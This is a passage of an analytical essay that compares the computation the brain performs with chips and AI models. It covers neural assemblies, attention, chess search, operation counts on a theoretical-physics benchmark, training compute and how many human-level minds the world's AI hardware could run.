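A separate neuron for each possible event would solve the problem but take too many neurons. With 10,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs, there are 10,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10¹¹ sentences of this form, about one for every neuron in the brain. Another proposal, from the 1980s, relies on timing. The neurons for "dog" fire in step with the neurons for "chaser", and the neurons for "cat" fire at other moments.

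Programmers hardly notice the problem. With the serial numbers that Byrnes suggested, such as 17 for dog, 31 for cat and 52 for chase, a program can store "the dog chased the cat" as the record (52, 17, 31), with the chaser always in second place. The record (52, 31, 17) then means that the cat chased the dog. The numbers work as pointers to all the program's information about dogs, cats and chasing.

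### How groups of neurons might combine ideas

In *Brain computation by assemblies of neurons* (2020), Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues proposed a system called the Assembly Calculus. An assembly is a large set of densely connected neurons in one brain area that fire together when a person thinks of a particular thing, such as a dog.

In the largest version of the model, each area has 10 million neurons, and any two neurons have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a connection. In each round of activity, only the 10,000 neurons with the strongest input in each area fire, because inhibition silences the rest. If a neuron fires and one of its targets fires in the next round, the connection between them becomes 10% stronger.

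An operation called project copies an assembly into another area. The "dog" assembly fires repeatedly into the second area. In the first round, the 10,000 neurons there that receive the most input fire. In the second round, those neurons also excite one another, so a different set fires, sharing about half its members with the first. The connections keep strengthening and the set changes less each round, until it stabilizes after about ten rounds. From then on, the copy fires whenever the original does.

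Merge combines two assemblies into a new one. To build "the dog chased the cat", the brain might merge "chased" with "cat", then merge the result with "dog". In each merge, the two assemblies fire together into a third area, and the neurons they activate there fire back at them. Once all three have settled, strong connections run in both directions, so the brain can get from the phrase to its parts and back. Merge uses five areas, because two more assemblies have to keep the original pair firing. About 50,000 of the 50 million neurons are firing at any moment.

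Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou (2021), in *A Biologically Plausible Parser*, used a version of the calculus to work out the grammar of sentences. In their simulations, assemblies settled within 10 to 20 rounds, even when several areas took part. They suggest thinking of a round as 20 milliseconds, so one merge takes

10 to 20 rounds × 20 milliseconds = 200 to 400 milliseconds.

They estimate 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per word, allowing for some extra steps. That is about the speed of speech, since a narrator reading 160 words a minute takes 0.375 seconds per word.

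A firing neuron reaches about 10,000 others in each area it connects to. Merge uses roughly ten sets of connections within and between its five areas, so each round involves about 10 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10⁹ synaptic events, and the whole merge takes 1 to 2 × 10¹⁰.

A chip can combine the same two ideas by writing a record with two pointers. This takes a few operations and perhaps a ten-millionth of a second, even if the chip has to wait for main memory. That is at least 2 million times faster than the neurons.

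The comparison is a little unfair, because an assembly can do things a serial number can't. Even when fewer than half of its neurons fire at first, most or all of the rest usually follow, so a partial reminder can bring back the whole idea. Ideas that often occur together also come to share 8% to 10% of their neurons. A program that needs these abilities can represent each idea as a vector (a long list of numbers), with similar vectors for similar ideas. It can then combine two vectors with one matrix multiplication. The table assumes vectors with one number for each firing neuron in an assembly.

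| | Smaller areas | Larger areas |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in each area | 1 million | 10 million |
| Neurons firing at once in each area | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Synaptic events in one merge | 1 to 2 × 10⁸ | 1 to 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Operations to combine two vectors | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| Operations to write two pointers | a few | a few |

Even with vectors, composition takes 25 to 50 times fewer operations on the chip than synaptic events in the neurons. It therefore looks like a clear example of the kind of step that Byrnes says neurons can carry out only in a roundabout way.

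### How good the evidence is

The Assembly Calculus is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has observed a merge in living tissue. There is better evidence for assemblies themselves. *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (Pompili, Todorova and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from rats in which neurons in another region responded to an assembly as a whole, not just to its separate members. *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain* (Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2020) shows that more realistic simulated neurons can attach a role to an idea in a similar way.

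But the calculus requires synapses to change usefully in a fraction of a second, which few other models assume. It also needs commands that switch whole areas on and off. Papadimitriou and colleagues added these to make the system programmable and acknowledge that they have less biological support than the other operations.

The parser analysed all 200 test sentences correctly, but they followed ten patterns it was designed to handle and drew on a vocabulary of only 100 words. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the researchers had also supplied an assembly for each word in advance. Mitropolsky and colleagues claim only that simulated neurons can analyse sentences this way, not that the brain does.

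Their example "the big bad problem is scary" shows how awkward composition can be for neurons. A program would create another record for the second adjective, but the parser has only one area for adjectives, so "bad" replaces "big" when it arrives. The researchers fixed this by adding areas that link each adjective to the one before. They suggest that a limited number of such areas could explain why people struggle with complicated sentences.

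### Binding with attention

Language models use a much less efficient method than pointers. A transformer, the usual type of language model, represents each token as a vector and uses it to calculate a query, a key and a value, which are roughly a question, a label and some content. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, then adds up their values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query.

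Suppose the model has reached "chased" in our sentence, and the match scores are 3 for "dog" and 0 for "the". If we ignore the verb's match with itself, the standard formula gives "dog" a weight of e³ ÷ (e³ + e⁰) ≈ 95% and "the" a weight of 5%. The vector for "chased" now contains information about the dog. When the model reaches "cat", it can collect information about the chase in the same way. The model runs many of these comparisons in parallel and can use different ones for different roles, which helps it distinguish the animal chasing from the animal being chased.

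Models use attention instead of pointers, despite the extra arithmetic, in large part because attention is easier to train. Attention weights vary smoothly, so backpropagation can adjust them a little at a time. Training can't improve a pointer this way because a pointer either refers to an item or it doesn't.

Models also seem to learn something like serial numbers. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models add matching tags to the vectors of items that belong together, such as a person and the city they live in.

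The arithmetic per token grows with the length of the text. In a model of GPT-3's size that uses full attention in every layer, comparing a new token with one earlier token takes about 5 million operations. With 2,000 earlier tokens, attention takes about 10¹⁰ operations per token, as many as the synaptic events in a merge between large areas, but only 3% of the model's total work. With a million earlier tokens, attention takes 5 × 10¹² operations per token, 13 times as many as the rest of the model. At one byte per number, the keys and values would also fill 2.4 terabytes, or the memory of nine Rubins. Newer models reduce the arithmetic and memory needed by sharing keys and values or by attending to only part of the text. The brain doesn't have this problem because people keep only a few items in mind at once.

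Attention doesn't bind perfectly. In 2025 Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger gave nine language models lists of facts such as "Ann loves pie" and studied how the models identified who loves pie. The models relied partly on an item's position in the list. This method became unreliable in the middle of long lists, and the models compensated with others, including one that works like a direct pointer.

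Another 2025 test, by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, used puzzles that combine many simple steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. Seven disks take 127 moves and ten take 1,023. The models solved small stacks, but their success fell to zero as the stacks grew, even when the researchers gave them the solution method. Critics pointed out that the longest answers didn't fit within the models' output limits and that some puzzles of another type had no solution. The test also used models from early 2025, and AI systems have since proved major mathematical theorems, so failures like these are weak evidence about what transformers can eventually combine.

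### How people search

When people plan, they imagine an action and what might follow, then compare the results. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) measured how far ahead people look in a game similar to noughts and crosses, where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The study fitted a search program to each person's choices. The program gives each position a quick score, explores the most promising moves first and drops those that look bad. It sometimes misses a feature of the board, as a person might.

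The program matched people best when it looked four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. This estimate may be too high, because earlier studies found lower numbers and the program often kept searching after its decision was settled. Plans also became vaguer for later moves.

Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits per second, which also suggests that human search is slow. In one of their examples, a champion memorised a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes about 65 bits, so the rate was about 12 bits per second. Their estimates for reading and speech are around 30 to 45 bits per second, while our senses gather about a billion.

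Thought may still take a lot of computation. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate counts only information that affects the outcome of a task. Choosing one of 32 possible chess moves conveys five bits, whether the player picks at random or thinks for an hour.

The low rate shows how narrow human search is. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, although they would play much better if they could examine many at once. Zheng and Meister find this puzzling because the brain seems to have neurons to spare. A model with only 2,000 neurons reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple decisions, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies. Zheng and Meister suggest that thought has this limit because it evolved from early nervous systems, which steered an animal that could move in only one direction at a time.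 A chip has no such history, and a programmer can let it explore thousands of possibilities at once.

### What chess programs showed

The table gives the approximate number of chess positions that various players could examine per second. The figure for Garry Kasparov, then world champion, is from IBM, which built Deep Blue.

| Player | Year | Positions per second |
|---|---|---|
| Garry Kasparov | 1997 | up to 3 |
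| Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer | 1997 | up to 200 million |
| Pocket Fritz 4, on a mobile phone | 2009 | under 20,000 |
| Stockfish | 2018 | 60 million |
| AlphaZero | 2018 | 60,000 |

Kasparov won one match against Deep Blue and narrowly lost another while examining tens of millions of times fewer positions, so he must have been much better at choosing which ones to examine. DeepMind's AlphaZero brought some of this skill to computers. It learned by playing against itself and used a neural network to evaluate positions and suggest moves. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155 games and lost six while searching a thousandth as many positions per second.

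In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind removed the search altogether. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how good each legal move is, and it plays the move with the best prediction. Against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, about the level of a grandmaster. With 30 legal moves and about 80 tokens for each prediction, one decision takes around 10¹² operations, while the brain handles 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events in ten seconds of thought.

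A learned model can replace search while it plays, but the search must still be done beforehand. The transformer learned from 15 billion Stockfish evaluations, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years to produce. Human experts may do something similar when they turn years of slow analysis into quick intuition.

We can also use these programs to check Paul Christiano's remark that superhuman chess takes less than an insect's brain. His remark holds for AlphaZero if we compare its adjustable numbers with a bee's synapses, as Byrnes did, but not if we compare operations. AlphaZero's network needs about 3 × 10⁹ operations per position, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁴ per second, as many as Byrnes allows for a whole human brain. A bee with a billion synapses, each receiving one spike per second, handles only 10⁹ synaptic events per second.

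Pocket Fritz is better evidence for Christiano's view. It ran on a phone with a 528 MHz processor, so it probably performed fewer than 10⁹ operations per second. In 2009 it won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9.5 points out of 10 and a performance rating of 2898, higher than any person's official rating up to then. Strong chess can take fewer operations per second than a bee's brain performs, though one tournament is a small sample.

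### Where chips search badly

GPUs are less suited to search than to matrix multiplication. Their arithmetic circuits work in groups of 32 that all carry out the same instruction at once. If 32 lines of search each need a different instruction, the group has to run them one after another, at 1/32 of its normal speed. Search also involves following pointers through memory, and a GPU may wait 500 clock ticks for the data that determines where to look next. A single line of search on an RTX 4090 can therefore take only about 5 million steps per second. This wastes most of the card's capacity, but it is still much faster than the 50 steps per second possible with neurons that need 20 milliseconds per step.

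AlphaZero largely avoided the problem. Ordinary processors tracked the branching search and sent positions in batches to chips designed for neural networks. Evaluating each position took 3 × 10⁹ operations, so tracking the search was a small part of the work. GPUs therefore suit search when each evaluation takes a large network, but not when evaluations are simple.

Language models have a different weakness, which is that they search slowly because they search by writing. A reasoning model writes one token at a time as it proposes a step, checks it and perhaps goes back to try another. If each step takes 50 tokens, a model running on an RTX 4090 at 125 tokens per second for one user examines 2.5 steps per second. That is close to IBM's figure for Kasparov and 24,000 times slower than AlphaZero. With batching, the model could follow 28 lines of reasoning at once and examine 70 steps per second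 in total, but the lines can't share what they find unless the program passes text between them.

A language model may not need to write out its reasoning steps. In 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a small language model to take its own internal vector as the next input in place of a written token. The vector could represent several possible next steps at once, which helped on logic problems that required a lot of searching.

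### Choosing what to search

A sceptic could object that these are toy operations. The rules of chess determine the legal moves, but the inventors of quantum mechanics had no list of possible theories to choose from. On this view, combining two ideas or checking the result is easy, and most of the work of thinking is choosing which ideas to combine.

The Assembly Calculus supports the objection. Papadimitriou and colleagues' program for producing a sentence begins by finding a suitable verb, subject and object for what the speaker wants to say, and they assume that the brain can already do this. Merging also accounts for very little of the brain's activity. If the brain merges one pair of ideas at a time, the larger version of the model uses

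10¹⁰ synaptic events ÷ 0.2 seconds = 5 × 10¹⁰ events per second,

which is 0.05% to 0.5% of the brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. Replacing every merge with a pointer would therefore save less than 1% of the total. Cheap composition can't justify the factor of 100 that Byrnes takes off his estimate.

Experiments on people also show that choosing matters. Over five sessions, van Opheusden and colleagues' players improved by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Looking further ahead accounted for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer features for 46. Experts also remembered the features that matter better, which probably let them judge more positions in the same time.

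If a player has 30 possible moves at each turn, looking six moves ahead means examining 30⁶ = 729 million sequences. Narrowing each choice to three good moves reduces this to 3⁶ = 729, so the player could use a million times as much computation on each sequence without increasing the total.

Making tea involves about 45 small tasks, and the brain has to keep switching between them and sending the right information to each. Zheng and Meister speculate that this routing may explain why the regions involved in thought need billions of neurons. A chip can change where it sends data by using a different address, so using many neurons for routing could be another workaround that machines don't need. But nobody knows how the brain decides what to send where.

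Chess suggests that choosing is mostly learned pattern recognition, which GPUs do well. The transformer that plays without searching relies almost entirely on this, but it had billions of reliable judgements to learn from. Mathematicians can get similar feedback from programs that check proofs, while scientists may wait years for the result of an experiment.

Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that people's main advantage over AI is their ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things, not what they already know. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind no smarter than a crow, but designed for science, would do science better than people. We can't use chess to judge whether Christiano is right, because both AlphaZero and the transformer needed an enormous number of examples of the same game. We have no comparable count of operations for a machine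 that has to learn what is worth trying from a few examples, as a scientist in a new field does.

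## What AI systems achieve per operation, and how many the world's chips could run

According to Byrnes's figures, a forward and a backward pass through GPT-3 take a tenth as many operations as a 0.3-second thought in a tenth of the cortex. But the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP for a model of GPT-3's size, which is a third as many operations as the thought.

The weak point of this comparison is its unit, since nobody knows whether producing one token achieves as much as 0.3 seconds of thought. A whole problem with a checkable answer is a better unit.

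### The operations in a physics problem

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and gave them to AI agents without hints. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem requires finding a paper about a kind of black hole in five-dimensional spacetime, adapting its equations to four dimensions and writing a program to solve them. One of the black hole paper's authors took about a day to do this.

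One agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose size is public. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese company that built it, gives it 552 billion weights, of which it uses 8 billion for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. The agent solved 27 of the 50 problems. Over all 50, it read 12.84 million new tokens and wrote 23.02 million. At two operations per active weight, that comes to

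12.84 × 10⁶ × 2 × 8 × 10⁹ + 23.02 × 10⁶ × 2 × 16 × 10⁹ ≈ 9.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP,

or 3.5 × 10¹⁶ for each problem solved, including the operations spent on failures. A brain that handles 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second gets through 2.9 × 10¹⁸ in an eight-hour day, about 80 times as many. For this kind of work, then, the model needs roughly 0.01 FLOP per synaptic event. That happens to be the ratio Byrnes reached when he took off a factor of 100 without justifying it. If the brain handles only 10¹³ events per second, the ratio is about 0.1.

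The count leaves out attention. The agent reused about 990 million tokens from its cache, and although the model doesn't fully reprocess them, it has to compare new tokens with them. Even if attention made the total ten times larger, it would still be an eighth of the brain's. The 27 solved problems may also be easier than the rest. If an expert could solve each in an hour, the brain would use only ten times as many events as the model uses operations, before counting attention.

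For the same problem, a small machine would spend far more time reading the model's weights from memory than doing arithmetic. An RTX 4090 running at 20% of its peak 8-bit speed could do the arithmetic for an average attempt in under two and a half minutes. But at one byte per weight, the model fills the memory of 23 such cards, and it writes about 460,000 tokens per problem. If the cards work one at a time, reading the active weights for all those tokens takes about two hours.

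### Prices without operation counts

The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong until the physicists who set the problems found errors in their own solutions. The agent cost an average of $2.33 per problem, compared with $480 for eight hours of an engineer's time at $60 an hour.

| Agent's model | Problems solved | Average price per problem | Operations per problem |
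|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 | unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 | unknown |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 | about 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of weights in their leading models, so outsiders can't calculate operations from token counts. They can still make a rough comparison with the brain. Astra read and wrote only about 77,000 new tokens per problem. If we leave out attention, it would need about 19 trillion active weights to use as many operations per problem as the expert's brain. That is more than 1,000 times the number of active weights in DeepSeek's model.

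Prices are a poor substitute for counting operations. At $3.50 an hour, $2.33 rents a Rubin for 40 minutes, enough for 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at 20% of its peak speed, or about three days of an expert's brain activity. But the same method gives 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for DeepSeek's model, about 140 times the number calculated from its weights. The price also has to cover cached tokens, time circuits spend idle waiting for memory, and any profit.

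Other results from 2026 are more impressive but harder to convert into operations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. It tests the ability to work out unfamiliar tasks, which Byrnes considers people's main advantage over AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

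AI agents have also proved famous open conjectures. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down in a finite time. This settled a Millennium Prize problem. Another AI proof settled an old question in percolation theory, which studies when random links join up into an endless path. Chandra and colleagues cite both proofs but don't give their costs. We can't estimate those costs from the $2.33 spent on a calculation that uses known techniques, because nobody knew how to find these proofs.

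### Is an expensive ingredient missing?

Byrnes found it implausible that the brain's work is more than 1,000 times harder to compute than what a language model does on one graphics card. DeepSeek used 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per solved physics problem, which is only 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s when spread over an eight-hour day. If an expert's thinking required 1,000 times as much, a machine would need 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about a third of what one Rubin can sustain at 20% of its peak. The machine would cost more than an engineer only if the factor were above about 50,000.

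The computational physicist who argued with Byrnes thought a factor above 1,000 fairly likely, partly because language models learn from far more text than any person could read. *TheoPhysEval* also provides evidence for this reading. When Chandra and colleagues cut off the agents' web access, Astra's score fell only from 98% to 92%, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. They conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. A model that remembers how others solved similar problems can solve a new one in few operations, so a low operation count may reflect recall more than invention.

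Some of the failures also look like recall. On the black-hole problem, two of the weaker agents found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas in four dimensions. Chandra and colleagues also say that agents working alone haven't yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, though they haven't measured it, agents propose problems that physicists find dull and are bad at switching from a problem that proves too hard to a simpler one that is still interesting.

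Recall can't explain the proofs, since no text contained them. It also seems a poor explanation for the rise on ARC-AGI-3, though the 30-point gap between the two setups shows that some of the score depends on the software around the model. These results leave open how much computation the systems needed. If an agent had to try an enormous number of approaches to find a proof, choosing what to try may be the part that takes the most computation, but we can't tell without the missing operation counts.

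A missing ingredient also needn't require much computation. Byrnes thinks that AI as inventive as von Neumann will require important new ideas, but he expects it to run on a gaming PC. The vast amount of training data that today's models use is evidence that they lack something people have, but it doesn't show that the missing part needs thousands of times more arithmetic. The best way to look for evidence of that is to compare how much computation people and machines use to learn.

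### A lifetime of learning and a training run

A billion seconds is about 32 years. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a person who learns for that long uses

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Large training runs passed this figure years ago. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024, which is 38 lifetimes' worth. According to Longterm Wiki, more than 30 models had been trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, and training computation grows by a factor of four to five each year.

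Developers no longer publish such figures for most leading models, but we can estimate how much computation they could do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. The H100, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. A tenth of that fleet, running for 100 days at 20% of its peak, would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That equals 600 lifetimes of brain computation at Carlsmith's rate, or 6,000 at Byrnes's limit of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

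People learn over a lifetime with less computation than the largest models use in training, unless the brain performs more than about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Lifetime learning therefore gives no evidence that human learning depends on something that requires more computation than machines can perform.

The amount of data explains most of the gap that puzzled Byrnes between a training-to-running ratio of about 20 for a person and Karnofsky's several hundred million for AI. Suppose that a model works at the pace of one token every 0.3 seconds. It then produces about 10⁸ tokens in a year, at two operations per weight. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so

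training ÷ one year's running = 6 × tokens in training ÷ (2 × 10⁸).

Meta trained its model on 15.6 trillion tokens, which makes the ratio about 450,000. A person who took in one token every 0.3 seconds for 20 years would receive 2 × 10⁹ tokens, about 7,500 times fewer than the model. The backward pass accounts for the remaining factor of three. At one token every 0.3 seconds, Karnofsky's figure would require training on about 10¹⁶ tokens, nearly 700 times as many as Meta used.

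*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* mentions an explanation from Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, for why people need so little data. Under the "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, a developer gets the best language model for a given amount of computation by using about 20 training tokens per weight. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a weight, the brain should learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take 19 million years at one token every 0.3 seconds. Our ancestors' lives were far too short for that, so evolution produced a large brain that learns from little experience. Developers have plenty of text and can train smaller networks for longer.

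Byrnes suspects that this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the answer. He thinks the brain's useful memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. People also stop improving at many skills long before the end of their lives, which would be odd if they were millions of years short of the best amount of practice. And the rule comes from transformers, while the cortex probably learns differently.

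A high ratio is not a great obstacle to feasibility, because a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it likes. The run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $170 million on Rubins. Shared among a million copies that each work 2,000 hours, the training cost adds about 8 cents an hour. This cost would matter more if each copy had to learn a different job from scratch.

### Do language models and the brain's language areas compute the same thing?

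If a language model and the brain's language areas run the same algorithm, comparing how many operations each uses is the comparison of substrates that Byrnes asked for. Cannell thinks they mostly do, because he believes the task of predicting language determines the solution. In his discussion with Byrnes he called this uncontroversial, though he later said the word was partly a joke. He estimates that the language areas use about 10²² operations to learn, compared with 3 × 10²³ for training GPT-3.

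His evidence comes from brain recordings of people reading or listening. Researchers give the same text to a language model and record the numbers inside it. They look for weighted sums of those numbers that match the brain's activity, and test the match on text they held back. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 models. The best ones predicted nearly all of the variation that wasn't noise in some recordings, and models that were better at guessing the next word generally matched the brain better. In 2022 Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King found a partial match in 102 people who read sentences in a scanner. The match depended mainly on how well the model could predict words from their context.

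To study the order of processing steps, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in epilepsy patients listening to a podcast and compared the signals with the layers of GPT-2 XL. In higher language areas, activity soon after each word matched the model's early layers, and later activity matched its later layers. When a word was surprising, the brain also showed some processing that the model lacked.

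Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that results of this kind are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. In ordinary photographs, for example, an object's shape and texture are correlated, so a model that relies on texture can predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape. To detect the difference, researchers have to run experiments that change one feature and keep the other constant. Bowers and colleagues wrote mainly about vision but extended the criticism to language.

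Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues found a problem of this sort in 2024, when they reanalysed recordings that Schrimpf had used. Brain scans taken close together in time resemble one another, so if a test splits neighbouring sentences between the fitting data and the held-back data, a simple model given only the time of each scan can do better than a language model. With a stricter split, the length and position of the sentences accounted for much of what an untrained model had seemed to explain.

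Byrnes objects with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, with shared filters, and scientists had invented only networks without shared filters. They would train one, find similar features in similar layers, and wrongly conclude that the brain works the same way. The best clue to their mistake would be that their network needed many more examples to learn. Language models also need far more examples than people do. Another participant in the discussion thought the recordings showed only that some brain areas respond to "cat" when parts of the model do, which falls well short of showing that the two are useful for the same tasks.

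The recordings make it likely that models and brains represent many of the same features of language, but they don't establish that both take the same steps. The operation counts for GPT-3 and the cortex may therefore be for two different methods, which makes it harder to estimate how much computation a chip would need to run the brain's own algorithm.

Even a perfect match with the brain's language areas would cover only a small part of thought. People who lose most of their language after a stroke can often still calculate and play chess. Cannell accepts this limit and has compared making GPT-3 bigger to enlarging only the language areas of a brain. But the agents that solved the physics problems also run on models trained largely on text, so training of this kind can produce skills that people don't seem to get from their language areas.

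### Dividing up the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. This unit counts each chip according to its peak 8-bit speed, so one Rubin is worth nearly nine. The total is

20.2 × 10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²² operations per second.

The table divides it by four estimates of what one mind needs at human speed.

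| Estimate | FLOP/s per mind | Minds at peak speed | Minds at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 400 million | 80 million |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 10¹⁵ | 40 million | 8 million |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 400,000 | 80,000 |
| Dettmers's estimate | 10²¹ | 40 | 8 |

A machine can work all 168 hours of a week. On Byrnes's figure, existing chips running at 20% of peak speed could do the work of about 340 million people with 40-hour jobs, nearly a tenth of the world's workforce. OpenAI's chips alone could have run about 7 million such minds at the end of 2025. On Carlsmith's figure, the world's chips could do the work of about 34 million people, equal to a fifth of the American workforce.

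If a mind needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the total falls to about 340,000 workers. That would be a large number of scientists, but too few to change the labour market. If a mind needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, the world's chips could run eight, and each would occupy 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI owned or rented at the end of 2025.

The choice of row affects the result much more than errors in the chip count do. Most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they include delivered chips that aren't running yet. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, instead used data centres' electricity use to estimate that the world's AI hardware could sustain 1.8 × 10²¹ to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2024. Epoch AI's later total comes to 8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at 20% of peak.

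Growth matters more, because computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the stock would have nearly doubled between March and December 2026, and would take about five years to close the 100-fold gap between the second and third rows.

The number of minds in use could be much larger than the number running at once. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems by the roles they fill, such as secretary or virtual friend, and notes that one model on one group of GPUs might serve as a hundred different friends. He expects there could be hundreds of millions of such systems by the early 2030s, and thinks demand is more likely than computing power to limit their number. His definition doesn't require human-level ability, so some of these systems could need far less computation than a human brain performs.

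All these totals assume that data reaches the circuits in time. Epoch AI puts the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes per second. If each mind has to read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second, as Byrnes suggests, that bandwidth is enough for 70 million minds, close to the 80 million that the chips' arithmetic capacity allows. If each mind has to fetch a byte for each of 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second, as Cannell calculated, the total drops to 700,000.

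Storage could lower the total further. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and newer chips have about as much memory relative to their speed. The world's chips would hold roughly 1.6 million terabytes, enough for 16 million minds of 100 gigabytes each but only 16,000 of 100 terabytes. Copies of one mind could share most of their memory and their reads from it, so these lower totals apply to minds that have each learned different things. The limit on bandwidth is also easing, since total bandwidth has been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, faster than arithmetic capacity.
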